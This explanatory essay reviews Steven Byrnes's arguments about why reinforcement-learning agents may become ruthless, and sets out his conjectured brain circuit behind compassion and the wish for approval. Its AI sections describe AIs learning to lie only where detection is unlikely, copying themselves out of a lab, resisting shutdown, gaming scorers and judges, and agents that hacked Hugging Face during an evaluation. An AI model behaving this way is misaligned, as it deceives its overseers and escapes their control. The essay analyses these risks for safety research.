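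Suppose an agent with no social drives watches a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. It learns that people who queue get ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. If it likes ice cream, it may join the queue, but it hasn't acquired any wish to queue, so it will push in if that is quicker and brings no trouble. Most people who see Ahmed also feel a slight urge to do as he does, which Byrnes traces to their innate rewards. He thinks this urge makes people bad at imagining an agent without it, so they assume that an agent that finds it worthwhile to cooperate 95 percent of the time will also cooperate in the other 5 percent.

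### Specification gaming

Specification gaming occurs when an AI scores well on its stated objective in a way the programmer didn't intend. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, keeps a long list of cases. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), another of Byrnes's posts, retells one in which a student used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program learned to request moves so far away that its opponent crashed, so it won by default. In the racing game Coast Runners, an RL agent accumulated points by driving its burning boat in circles instead of following the course.

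Programmers deal with this by trial and error. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop", and he agrees that it works very well today. He expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the programmers' intervention. An agent that thinks its programmers may switch it off can prepare for that, for instance by behaving well until they no longer can, just as a person packs a lunch when the cafeteria may be closed. If he is right, many years of better demonstrations and rising profits would be very weak evidence of what happens after that point.

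Byrnes thinks an AI this clever would understand what its programmers had meant, but he doubts that it would care. Programmers write the reward function in code, and an RL algorithm raises the reward that the code computes, whatever they had in mind. He borrows an illustration from the writer Scott Alexander's *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work* (2015), in which aliens land on Earth and announce that they created us and meant us to eat our children, but made a mistake. We could understand them perfectly and would still refuse to let them correct it.

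Training can also go wrong through what RL researchers call goal misgeneralisation. An agent judges a plan in advance by its critic's estimate, and the critic can be wrong about situations unlike any it has learned from. People are the clearest example. Many refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though it would be highly rewarding. Some people with addictions take naltrexone, which in effect edits their own reward function. Most of us would applaud this, but a programmer who had written that reward function would have lost control of what the agent wanted.

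### Learning not to get caught

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) argues that punishing bad behaviour fails with any reward function that depends only on outward actions and outcomes. Byrnes calls such functions behaviourist, after the school of psychology that studied behaviour and refused to discuss thoughts. One example is the score in a video game. Another is the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because the model that rates an LLM's answers, which is trained on people's judgments, reads only those answers. Byrnes thinks people can turn out differently because human rewards depend partly on thoughts.

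Here is the problem with invented numbers. An AI gains 5 points of reward from a convenient lie, such as claiming to have checked a calculation. If its supervisor detects the lie, it loses 20. When the chance of detection is q, the expected payoff from lying is

5 − 20q

so lying pays whenever q is below 0.25.

The supervisor has to catch more than a quarter of each kind of lie the AI can distinguish, not just more than a quarter of lies overall. Suppose she catches 90 percent of lies about easy calculations and 2 percent of lies about hard ones, and both kinds are equally common. An AI that lies about everything faces an average q of 0.46 and loses an average of 4.2 points per lie, but an AI that lies only about the hard calculations gains an average of 4.6 points per lie. Detected lies help the AI learn to tell the two kinds apart, and each undetected lie produces a positive error in the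 critic (the δ of the earlier equation), which makes the AI more likely to tell that kind of lie again.

A harsher penalty is only a partial fix. If the AI loses 500 points when caught, lying raises its expected reward only when q is below 1 percent. Such cases may still exist, and the AI now has more to gain from recognising them. Byrnes concludes that the AI will end up with the motive "don't get caught lying", which the rewards always support, rather than "don't lie", which they support only some of the time.

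Byrnes's main example of where this leads is an AI in a laboratory that would secretly copy itself onto the internet if it could get away with it. The copy could then gather money and computing power, which are useful for almost any goal. If the AI's goal is to write an excellent scientific paper, its copy could run more experiments or hire ghostwriters. He says this argument isn't conclusive, because RL algorithms often fail to find the strategy that would earn the most reward.

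#### Traps, simple rules and better supervisors

Developers can set up honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and punish the AI for taking them. Byrnes compares the AI to a prisoner whom guards have caught escaping several times and severely punished. The prisoner has learned which escapes fail but still wants to be free, so he will walk out if a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open. Byrnes would use honeypots to check an AI's motives but wouldn't rely on them to shape those motives.

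The prisoner analogy assumes that the AI has already learned to like getting away with things, which is part of what it needs to show. The prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, but the AI's wants are still forming during training. It must have got away with some things to learn to like doing so. Byrnes thinks this is unavoidable, because serious deception grows out of minor faults that no supervisor catches every time. An AI may begin by omitting a trivial detail, then become hard to follow, and finally hide what it has done.

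Another hope is that the AI will learn "follow the rules" rather than "follow the rules unless nobody will find out" because the first is simpler. Byrnes replies that RL systems already learn rules with exceptions. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, can learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue. Simplicity might favor the rule without exceptions if the AI had no evidence either way, but here it has seen that some violations led to reward.

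Christiano suggested using a reward function that gets smarter along with the AI. A commenter on Byrnes's post about behaviourist rewards pointed out that developers could begin with a trustworthy human overseer, then have each aligned AI help oversee a slightly more capable one. Byrnes called this a valid counterargument and revised the passage. He still doubts that the method would work, because even a very good overseer misses something. He also distinguishes between preventing an act and preventing the wish to do it, since it is much easier to stop a small child from climbing Everest than to stop him from wanting to.

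### The reward button

Instead of trying to write a good reward function, programmers could let a person decide when to give reward. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers connecting the reward to a physical button on a wall. After a few presses, the AGI would want more, much as an animal does after a few doses of an addictive drug. Its owners could then offer to press the button in return for useful work.

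This might be profitable for a long time. But the AGI would want the button press and would regard the work only as a way to get it, so persuading its owners that a failed project had succeeded would work just as well. Byrnes suggests adding the words "ruthlessly maximize" to any proposed reward function, to notice strategies that a friendly reader overlooks. For example, the AGI could kidnap the supervisor's children and force her to keep pressing the button. An AGI that cares about future presses would also have a reason to stop anyone from disconnecting the button.

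### The exchange over "The Era of Experience"

In "The Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a more flexible reward. A neural network would compute it from things a computer can measure, chosen to suit the user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the mix of signals in response, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of independent learning.

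Byrnes replied to "The Era of Experience" in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He thinks the paper's reward scheme would produce something like a human sociopath. To raise a user's step count, an AI could attach her fitness tracker to a paint shaker. It could drug her to increase her sleep, or force her to exercise endlessly and prevent her from switching the AI off. Given five years to improve her Spanish, it could send out copies of itself to earn or steal money to pay for tutors or bribe the examiner.

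The fitness example reflects a more general problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) points out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Walking is usually a means to fitness, but an AI rewarded for steps has no reason to stop encouraging walking when more of it would injure the user.

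Silver has said that human feedback could deal with such cases. On a DeepMind podcast, he discussed the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the world with them. He suggested that an AI that responded to people's signs of distress would change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset anyone, though he didn't claim to have the answers and said much research remained. Byrnes answers that if signs of distress are part of the reward function, the AI can score well by forcing people to look happy. He also doubts that the adjustable mixture of signals would help. He calls the options "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a good method of choosing between them doesn't help if they all lead to dangerous behaviour.

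Byrnes hasn't shown that every mixture is dangerous, and he says he may be misreading Silver and Sutton's brief sketch. He asks them to write down an actual reward function so that others can look for the loophole. That seems a reasonable request, since they expect these systems to run on a reward function. Silver's proposal is in effect the usual debugging loop, with the user in place of the programmer. It should work as long as the AI can't control the feedback, but the sketch doesn't explain what would happen once it can.

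Silver and Sutton could limit the AI to short-term goals. Other DeepMind researchers have studied a method of this kind, called MONA, in which the AI doesn't pursue long-term plans that people can't understand. Byrnes thinks this would make the AI safer, but it would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton regard as a main attraction of their approach.

Sutton complained more broadly in a talk that people already treat future AIs as a threat although those AIs don't exist yet, and he asked whether the hostility comes from us. Byrnes points out that "The Era of Experience" itself predicts what future AIs will be able to do by reasoning about their algorithms. He thinks we can reason about the AIs' motives in the same way.

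### Whether agents want their reward

Much of this seems to assume that an RL agent wants reward. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejected that assumption in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). He argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking came just before it during training. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is thinking about rubbish at those moments, so training strengthens those thoughts. The robot may later find out what the button does, but no thought about the button has ever led to reward, so the robot has no motive to seize the button.

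In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner says that thinking of RL agents as reward maximisers led him to waste thousands of hours on theorems about why AIs would seek power. He still worries about people turning AI systems into agents.

Byrnes accepts part of this. His example of people who avoid addictive drugs shows that an agent can foresee a large reward and refuse it. He also says that his argument about lying doesn't require an AI that thinks about its reward. But Turner's robot seems safe partly because it acts on strengthened habits. A brain-like agent would have a world model that could represent the button and the person pressing it, and its critic would learn to value whatever reliably came just before a press.

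If a supervisor's smile triggers an agent's reward, the agent might come to value being nice, or it might come to value the smile. Byrnes expects it to value the smile, because the smile is easier to learn as a concept, closer in time to the reward and more tightly correlated with it. The agent would also keep learning after deployment, which would give it more chances to discover that it can get the smile without being nice. A system with frozen weights might keep doing nice things, such as binning rubbish, from habit.

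His other reply is that an agent can be ruthless without wanting reward. Its goals can be muddled or varied, and an AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips. It would be ruthless because it wouldn't care whether people lived or died, and nothing in an ordinary reward function would make it care.

This makes the position easier to defend, because Byrnes now needs to predict only that the agent won't care about people, not what it will want. That prediction is plausible for a system that starts from random numbers, but it doesn't cover what RL would do to a system that already had some concern for people.

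*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when agents start to reason about reward. An agent in the model may reason about how to get reward, or it may do well without thinking about reward at all. Training on more varied tasks makes reward reasoning more likely to take over. This makes sense because a trick for one task is useless in the next, while working out what earns reward is useful in every task. With enough variety, reward reasoning takes over even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. The toy model can't show where real systems lie relative to this threshold. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports that motives resembling reward-seeking have begun to appear in AI systems, but warns against concentrating on reward alone, because similar motives are about as plausible and carry different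 risks.

### Why language models are often considerate

Today's LLMs are the best counterexample to Byrnes's expectations. They are capable, and developers use RL on them, yet in ordinary conversation they are usually helpful and often kind. Byrnes thinks we can take this behavior largely at face value, except for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training) and the effects of heavy RL.

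He explains this by the first of his two sources of competence. As an LLM learns to predict human text, it also learns to produce it. If the next letter in the text is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context, without having to want to imitate anyone. Human brains can't learn this way, because predicting the sound of someone else's voice is a different task from sending commands to one's own larynx. People imitate others when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does.

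An LLM therefore learns considerate behaviour from the writing of people who mostly had social drives, even though it has no reward function that produces such drives. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a related idea, the persona selection model, in which an LLM learns from its training text to produce many characters, and later training mostly selects and refines one of them. If this is right, developers got a kind assistant largely because human writing already contained kind characters.

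It contains plenty of other characters too. In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), Byrnes matches each of the main ways to train an LLM with a typical kind of misbehaviour:

| What the model learns from | Typical misbehaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Any human vice, including jealousy and spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot "Sydney" (2023) |
| Approval from people | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
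| A program that checks the result | Satisfying the checker by any means | The 2026 attack on Hugging Face |
| Approval from another LLM | Tricking the judge, especially on hard tasks | Ryan Greenblatt's account of recent models |

Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had no RL at all, according to Byrnes, yet it picked fights and tried to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Imitation can evidently produce bad behaviour by itself. A commenter on the post objected that human vice explains the kind of misbehaviour but not why Sydney was so much worse than other models of its time. Byrnes doesn't answer this in the post, and he warns that he isn't a heavy user of LLMs and that their alignment isn't his main field. His scheme also describes only the models' behaviour, not their motives.

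The difference between the last two rows matters most for ruthlessness. An LLM judge can roughly follow the intention behind instructions written in ordinary language, so a model has to deceive it to get away with bad work. A checking program can't take the intention into account, which makes it much more like the reward functions that worry Byrnes. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) predicts that specification gaming will return as a serious problem in the next kind of AI because its developers will write the rewards in code.

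### What happens as reinforcement learning grows

If this explanation is right, then as developers rely more on rewards from automatic checkers, LLMs should become less considerate in situations that resemble that training. This can now be tested, because Andrej Karpathy, in a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), describes this kind of RL as the major new stage of LLM training in 2025.

Byrnes cites as support the lying and cheating that people have reported in models trained this way, such as OpenAI's o3. In April 2025 he considered o3's dishonesty minor and expected companies to fix it very soon without any new ideas. Companies may have fixed the lies he had in mind, but more serious incidents followed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Byrnes groups this with similar incidents at Anthropic,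 Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and attributes them to training with automatic checkers.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. A human burglar would have little use for that information, but we might expect it to matter to a system trained to satisfy a scorer.

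These events may have other explanations, though. The evaluation called for hacking, and human text describes many hackers, so imitation could account for some of the behaviour. Developers also gave agents more ability and freedom in the same years that they increased their use of RL, so we can't tell from a rise in incidents which change was responsible. Some of the setups were faulty. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations. Incident reports also leave out the enormous number of tasks in which nothing like this happened.

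The original training may be only part of the explanation for the Hugging Face attack. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed to a message board that the agents used and that OpenAI failed to notice for two and a half months. The commenter suggested that the board served as a shared memory, which let a short-lived aim of solving the task become a lasting aim of hacking into OpenAI to get the solution. If so, there would still be reason to worry about brain-like AGI, which would have lasting memory by design.

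A better test than counting incidents is whether the same model behaves differently depending on how it expects to be graded. Byrnes expects this of many current models because they learn from both automatic checkers and LLM judges. He predicts that they will guess which one is grading them, then exploit the letter of the task with a checker and try trickery with a judge. He says this matches observations by the blogger nostalgebraist, whose post prompted his own. Imitation of human vices wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. But nostalgebraist noticed it before Byrnes explained it, so it is weaker evidence for his explanation than a prediction made in advance would be.

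Nobody knows how quickly RL wears away the dispositions that a model took from human text. In the discussion of *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, the commenter who had said that a habit of reasoning might take very little information made the same point about a model's goals. The commenter thought heavy RL could produce a ruthless agent with a few leftover human habits, or something like an eager human with ruthless reflexes that it would disown on reflection. Byrnes called this view reasonable and said he couldn't calculate a limit either, though there is now some evidence from experience. He added that imitation can supply goals as well as facts. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once it has tools, it can carry out such plans.

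Byrnes expects the human influence to eventually disappear from any LLM that goes far beyond human knowledge. He imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find new sciences and technologies. Whether LLMs could ever do this is a separate dispute. If they could, Byrnes argues, they would have to choose which new ideas to keep based on what those ideas achieve. What they learned this way would gradually replace what they had learned from humans.

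A commenter replied that people have spent thousands of years keeping the ideas that worked and still have their social instincts, so LLMs that began with human-like dispositions might keep theirs too. But people didn't have to preserve those instincts through learning alone, because each generation was born with them. An LLM's considerateness is stored in the same weights that further training changes, so its developers would need some other way to preserve it.

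## How innate drives could produce compassion and the wish for approval

People are born with social instincts, but they aren't born knowing who their friends are or what a sad friend looks like. Byrnes describes the cortex as storing what they learn in a vast collection of unlabelled patterns, with entries something like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". One such pattern means "my friend is sad". The genome can't specify in advance which neurons will carry it, just as it can't for the mouse's neurons that represent a bird overhead. If caring about a sad friend is partly innate, some inborn circuit has to find the pattern without that information.

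Explaining how innate drives could produce compassion and the wish for approval is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which asks how symbols inside a mind become connected to what they mean. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post of Byrnes's introductory series, gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics seems to imply that she thinks you are stupid. Saying that the brain learns to feel hurt by such remarks explains little, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when it is right, and something has to produce that signal.

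Byrnes admits there may be no solution. In that case, the cortex must start out with some content, and much of his model of the brain is wrong. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he published in 2024 and revised in May 2026, sets out the solution he thinks is likely. It is still a preprint. He is very confident of the first steps and less confident of each later one, and he calls the circuits at the end "oversimplified at best".

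### A simpler case: imprinting

Goslings attach themselves to a conspicuous object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follow it around. The object is nearly always their mother, but goslings without a mother have followed boots and boxes.

Byrnes suggests that a crude detector in the gosling's brain responds to anything roughly mother-like. During those three hours, the detector trains a learned predictor, one of the Thought Assessors described earlier, to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently, leaving a predictor that responds to one particular goose or boot. Its output travels through a fixed, innate connection to the steering subsystem, where an innate circuit can reward the gosling for staying close.

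Imprinting is well known, but the circuit is a guess, and Byrnes says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct. Still, the circuit shows how an innate rule could become attached to a learned pattern that the genome never specified. The detector supplies the training signal, and it can be very crude as long as it is usually right while the predictor is learning.

### Noticing that someone is there

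Social instincts in people would start with detectors too. Nearly all animals treat members of their own species differently, for example when they mate, fight or huddle, so they must have some inborn way of recognising them. Byrnes thinks the cues in people include faces, voices, soft touch and the way a person walks. The detectors would be in the brainstem and respond to fairly simple patterns, so they would make mistakes.

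Learned predictors extend the detectors' range. Someone afraid of spiders gets nervous when one runs across the floor, and also when told that one is behind her. In Byrnes's explanation, a predictor's output can set off the inborn reaction by itself.

The predictor has to learn from the right thoughts. Someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appears shouldn't end up afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes thinks the detector prevents this by forcing the person's attention onto the spider before the predictor learns. A reader objected that a spider landing on an old exercise bike doesn't make people afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes answered that it probably does, very slightly, and that a few harmless encounters with bikes would erase the effect.

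When a detector picks up another person, it triggers what the 2026 revision of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* calls the social attention reflex. A predictor trained by the face and voice detectors can also trigger it, so the reflex occurs even when you think of someone who isn't there.

There is solid evidence that animals have inborn reactions to their own kind, and Byrnes says that rodent experiments have traced some of these to particular groups of neurons in the hypothalamus. That people have a single reflex that responds to all these cues is a conjecture. Byrnes doesn't know where this reflex would be, but his guess is the medial preoptic hypothalamus. He suggests that neuroscientists look for it by finding the brain's inborn face detector and following its outgoing connections.

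### Working out what they feel

In the account so far, the steering subsystem can detect that a person is present, but not how that person feels. Byrnes thinks the brain solves this by learning to label its own feelings and then briefly applying the same labels to someone else's.

The cortex receives signals about the state of the body (interoception) and learns concepts for bodily feelings much as it learns concepts for sights and sounds. Like its other concepts, these start without labels. But in this case the steering subsystem has innate signals for pleasure, pain, arousal and so on, which it can use as the correct labels to train a predictor. Each time a child feels pleasure, the predictor learns a little more about which pattern in her cortex accompanies the innate pleasure signal. Byrnes compares this to a linear probe, a simple tool AI researchers use to find the activity inside a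 neural network that corresponds to a given concept.

The predictor should learn only while the child is paying attention to her own body. Someone reading a novel about a furious man may think about intense rage while feeling only mild annoyance, or nothing. If the predictor kept learning during this, it would start to lose the connection between the concept of rage and real rage. Byrnes proposes that the brain sets the predictor's learning rate to zero when attention is elsewhere, though the predictor still produces an output.

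The remaining step is from one's own feelings to another person's. The social attention reflex directs attention towards the other person. Byrnes proposes that it also directs attention away from one's own body for a fraction of a second. Normally, signals from the body determine which feeling-concepts are active. Without those signals, the concepts respond to whatever else one is thinking about.

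Suppose you see your colleague Zoe smile. You know from your own life that smiling goes with pleasure, so her smile weakly activates your concept of pleasure. The predictor responds to the concept with a weak pleasure signal. A gate in the steering subsystem lets this signal through only during the social attention reflex, so the circuits beyond the gate can treat it as Zoe's pleasure instead of yours. You may be feeling miserable at that moment, but the predictor doesn't update to match your mood, because its learning is switched off.

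Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, though he says even that name may overstate what happens. It is fast and involuntary, like recognising a chair. You don't have to imagine yourself in Zoe's place or feel what she feels. It also isn't inherently kind, since a bully needs to detect that his victim is unhappy too.

The pause in learning matters because Byrnes doesn't think similarity between people is enough to sustain empathy. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that it is. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that are somewhat alike, such as tofu and feta.

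One of Byrnes's readers doubted that the thoughts "I'm happy" and "she's happy" have enough in common for a predictor to respond to both. The reader thought it more likely that people have inborn responses to facial expressions and other signs of emotion, such as a higher-pitched voice. Byrnes replied that the two thoughts overlap as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" do, since both of those include the concept of juggling. He added that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That is a good argument against an explanation that relies on faces, but it doesn't rule out inborn responses to tone of voice.

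If Byrnes is right, social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. The steering subsystem has a signal for pain but none for saxophones, so it can't use the information that someone is looking at a saxophone.

Some components, including involuntary attention and supervised learning in the amygdala, have independent support, but the way Byrnes combines them is conjecture. He doesn't know which chemical signals would disconnect the feeling-concepts from the body, and suggests acetylcholine or serotonin might be involved.

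### Turning the feeling into reward

Knowing that someone is in pain doesn't by itself make you want to help, so Byrnes proposes a further circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that turns the other person's apparent feeling into reward. He calls it the compassion/spite circuit. The reward depends on whether the person currently registers as a friend or an enemy, and on how much physiological arousal the encounter produces. This arousal is a brief jump in alertness that reflects how much seems to be at stake. For example, you may feel equally warm towards your neighbour and your boss, but react more strongly when your boss looks displeased.

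In a much simplified form, the circuit computes

reward = s × a × v

where s is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, a is arousal on a scale from 0 to 1, and v is the other person's inferred feeling, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). *Social drives 1* (2025), in which Byrnes explores the consequences of the circuit, divides the resulting rewards into four kinds. The numbers here are invented.

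| Kind of reward | Situation | s | a | v | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | A friend has toothache | +1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 |
| Approval Reward | A friend thanks you, delighted with your present | +1 | 0.9 | +0.6 | +0.54 |
| Schadenfreude Reward | A rival misses his train | −1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | +0.30 |
| Provocation Reward | A rival is furious at your joke about him | −1 | 0.9 | −0.7 | +0.63 |

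Each kind of reward can be positive or negative. If the friend's toothache goes away and he feels fine, Sympathy Reward becomes positive, and if the rival catches his train and is pleased, the reward in the third row becomes negative. The calculation is the same in every row. Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward differ only in whether the friend is thinking about you, and the two rewards that involve a rival differ in the same way. Arousal is higher in the second and fourth rows because getting someone's attention tends to raise it.

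The real circuit, if it exists, would be messier. Byrnes treats friendship as a matter of degree and suspects that separate groups of neurons represent friend and enemy, each inhibiting the other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. He also thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself. Nobody has identified the friend and enemy neurons, and he is unsure what activates them. One likely factor is whether good or bad things tend to happen when the other person is around.

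The formula seems to rule out some common reactions. A reader of *Social drives 1* asked about compassion for a wounded enemy soldier, since under the formula an enemy's pain should produce positive reward. Byrnes answered that you can see the same person as an enemy and then as a friend within a second or two, depending on what you are paying attention to. This is plausible, but it makes the formula much harder to refute, because any unexpected reaction can be explained as a switch between enemy and friend.

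The reader then proposed experiments, such as recording people's facial muscles while prompting them to admire and then condemn the same person. Byrnes doubted that these would be worth doing, because he could easily explain the results whichever way they came out. He puts more hope in the slow work of studying each small group of neurons in the hypothalamus, and in complete wiring diagrams of brains. Until such data exist, the main support for the circuit is that it makes sense of a lot of everyday experience, including Byrnes's own.

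### Why the same circuit makes people want approval

Byrnes used to think the wish for approval needed its own mechanism. A circuit that responds to Zoe's feelings in general would make you want her to be happy, but not necessarily happy with you.

His later answer relies on when your social attention reflex fires. While Zoe is talking to you, it may fire once a second or more, and she is probably thinking about you the whole time. When she is across the street and unaware of you, it fires much less. The feelings your circuit picks up are therefore disproportionately feelings about you, and you learn from the rewards to want people to feel good when they think of you.

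This could also explain why people differ in how much they want approval compared with how much compassion they feel. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly when someone looks her in the eye. Her circuit rewards her almost only when others are thinking about her, so she will learn to want admiration more than she wants others to be well.

People also want approval from some people much more than from others. Byrnes says his nine-year-old is desperate to impress his parents but barely cared what a four-year-old who idolised him thought. Byrnes once thought we want approval from people in proportion to how much we like and admire them. He now thinks it depends on how high the stakes feel, which is why a frown from a boss you only mildly like can ruin your weekend.

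Because arousal multiplies everything else, a person with very low arousal would have little sympathy and little desire for approval. If arousal (a) falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the penalty from the friend's toothache falls from 0.4 to 0.04. Hunger and most other drives would be unaffected. Byrnes thinks this is roughly what happens in the best-known kind of sociopathy. In the discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, someone asked why sociopaths often still seek status. He replied that the wish to dominate people comes mainly from a separate drive to feel feared, which may be strong in some sociopaths.

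### A child sees her friend fall

Nora, who is four, is drawing with chalk when her friend Sam falls off his scooter and starts to cry.

The cry triggers an inborn detector in her brainstem. She turns towards Sam and stops thinking about her drawing. Her own body is comfortable, but the social attention reflex also briefly disconnects her concepts of feelings from it.

Her cortex now represents Sam, the scooter and a scraped knee. Nora has learned from many falls that scraped knees and crying go with feeling bad, so her concept of feeling bad becomes weakly active. The predictor that learned to recognise this concept produces a signal, which passes through the open gate. Her steering subsystem now has the information that someone else feels bad.

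Sam registers as a friend and his cry is alarming, so the reward is something like +1 × 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4. Seeing Sam cry is unpleasant for Nora, and thoughts in which he stops seem better to her than thoughts in which he goes on, even if she doesn't understand that helping is good.

She goes over and pats him, as her father does when she falls, and Sam calms down. Suppose that her critic had estimated the value of the situation at −0.4. She now gets a reward of zero and has no more crying to expect, so the error in the earlier equation is

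δ = 0 + 0 − (−0.4) = +0.4

This positive error strengthens the thoughts that came just before it, such as "make Sam feel better". If Sam then smiles at her, he is probably thinking about her, and she gets some Approval Reward as well. Byrnes uses this to explain why people who relieve someone's suffering often end up feeling better than they did before they noticed the suffering.

After enough episodes like this, Nora wants Sam to be all right for its own sake. Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that has come to seem good in itself because it was active just before a reward. The desire will last only if later rewards keep reinforcing it. Nora may still wonder that evening whether Sam's knee hurts, even though she can't see or hear him.

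An onlooker could see Nora turn round at the start of this sequence and comfort Sam at the end. Byrnes is guessing at the steps in between.

### Why these rewards are not behaviourist

Nora's worry at bedtime comes from a thought alone, so a behaviourist reward function couldn't produce it. In Byrnes's more grown-up example, someone important says something confusing to you, and an hour later you realise it was a compliment. You feel pleasure when you realise this, although nothing has happened except a thought.

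The place in the brain where this generalisation happens matters. *Social drives 1* explains why with the example of a spider you have just seen. Suppose your innate reward function responds only to spiders in view. Your critic might at first extend the bad feeling to the thought of a spider nearby but out of sight. But the punishment would stop each time you closed your eyes, and your critic would learn that closing your eyes solves the problem.

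Byrnes thinks people avoid this because their learned predictors are part of the reward function. When you think about the hidden spider, a predictor sends a signal to the steering subsystem, which then issues real negative reward. The critic has nothing to unlearn, since the thought really is punishing. Likewise, believing that Sam is in pain is unpleasant for Nora even when he is out of sight.

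This affects the earlier argument about undetected lies. A person who tells one may still picture the other person's reaction and feel awful, a punishment that doesn't depend on anyone finding out.

But a reward that depends on thoughts also gives people a reason to manage their thoughts. Nora could make herself feel better by turning back to her drawing. Adults do the same when they stop calling a friend who is always miserable. They can also persuade themselves that a suffering person is fine, doesn't matter, deserves to suffer or isn't fully human. Each of these beliefs removes or changes a factor in the formula.

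Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to a friend's suffering. He suggests that love may hold their attention, and so may anxiety, because worrying thoughts are hard to put aside. Another reason he suggests is that people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, which he attributes to Approval Reward.

### Imagined observers, pride and self-image

If thoughts can produce reward, people can get some by imagining that others approve of them, without waiting for actual approval. This reward is much weaker than the reward from real praise, but it is immediate and takes no effort. *Social drives 2* (2025) describes this as an addiction that almost everyone has, and includes a guess that some people turn their attention to how they look to others 10,000 times a day.

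Nobody has counted these moments, and Byrnes says they can be too subtle for people to notice. He noticed one in himself while trying to explain a habit that wasted his time. Whenever someone he admired complimented one of his posts, he wanted to reread it straight away. He concluded that he was imagining that person reading and liking each paragraph.

Byrnes thinks the pleasure people feel at such moments is sometimes what we call pride. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud when she puts hers on, even when she is home alone. In his view, she is faintly imagining that her friends can see her.

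He uses the same mechanism to explain self-image. You can think about the pain in your knee, or you can think of yourself as a person with an injured knee, as if from the outside. The second kind of thought is closely associated with how you look to others, so Approval Reward strongly influences whether it feels good.

Byrnes then claims that people regard a desire as truly their own when it seems good in a thought of this second kind. Suppose a man enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If his friends admire walkers and make fun of readers, it feels good to think of himself as someone who walks. He will see walking as something he really wants and reading as a bad habit, and when he skips a walk to read, he will blame an addiction to the book. If his friends admired reading instead, he would blame restlessness for keeping him from his book.

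The division affects how he describes himself, and it determines what he uses willpower for and what he would change about himself if he could. Some evolutionary psychologists attribute this kind of thing to an evolved instinct for self-deception, but Byrnes considers that implausible as neuroscience. Byrnes used to attribute it to wishful thinking but no longer does. His current explanation depends on a theory of how people model themselves, which adds more conjecture to an account that already relies on a circuit nobody has found.

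In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that sympathy and approval lead to different types of desire. Sympathy Reward mostly produces consequentialist desires, such as wanting a future in which others feel good. By itself, it would give you some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. Approval Reward also produces virtue-based motivation, the desire to act as a certain kind of person now. In most people, the desire not to be someone who drugs a friend outweighs the motive to do it.

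Approval Reward can produce consequentialist desires, such as the wish to be famous, but it can also produce desires that don't aim at future approval. Byrnes points out that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Someone who tries to live up to a cartoon character's standards can't be planning to win its approval, because the character doesn't exist.

### Following and enforcing norms

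The wish for approval could also lead people to adopt social norms. If the people you care about value honesty, you will feel good when you are honest and imagine their reaction. The same applies if they value skateboarding or rigorous philosophy. People are selective about whose norms they adopt. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, and Byrnes thinks most people who see themselves as rebels are following the norms of someone else they admire.

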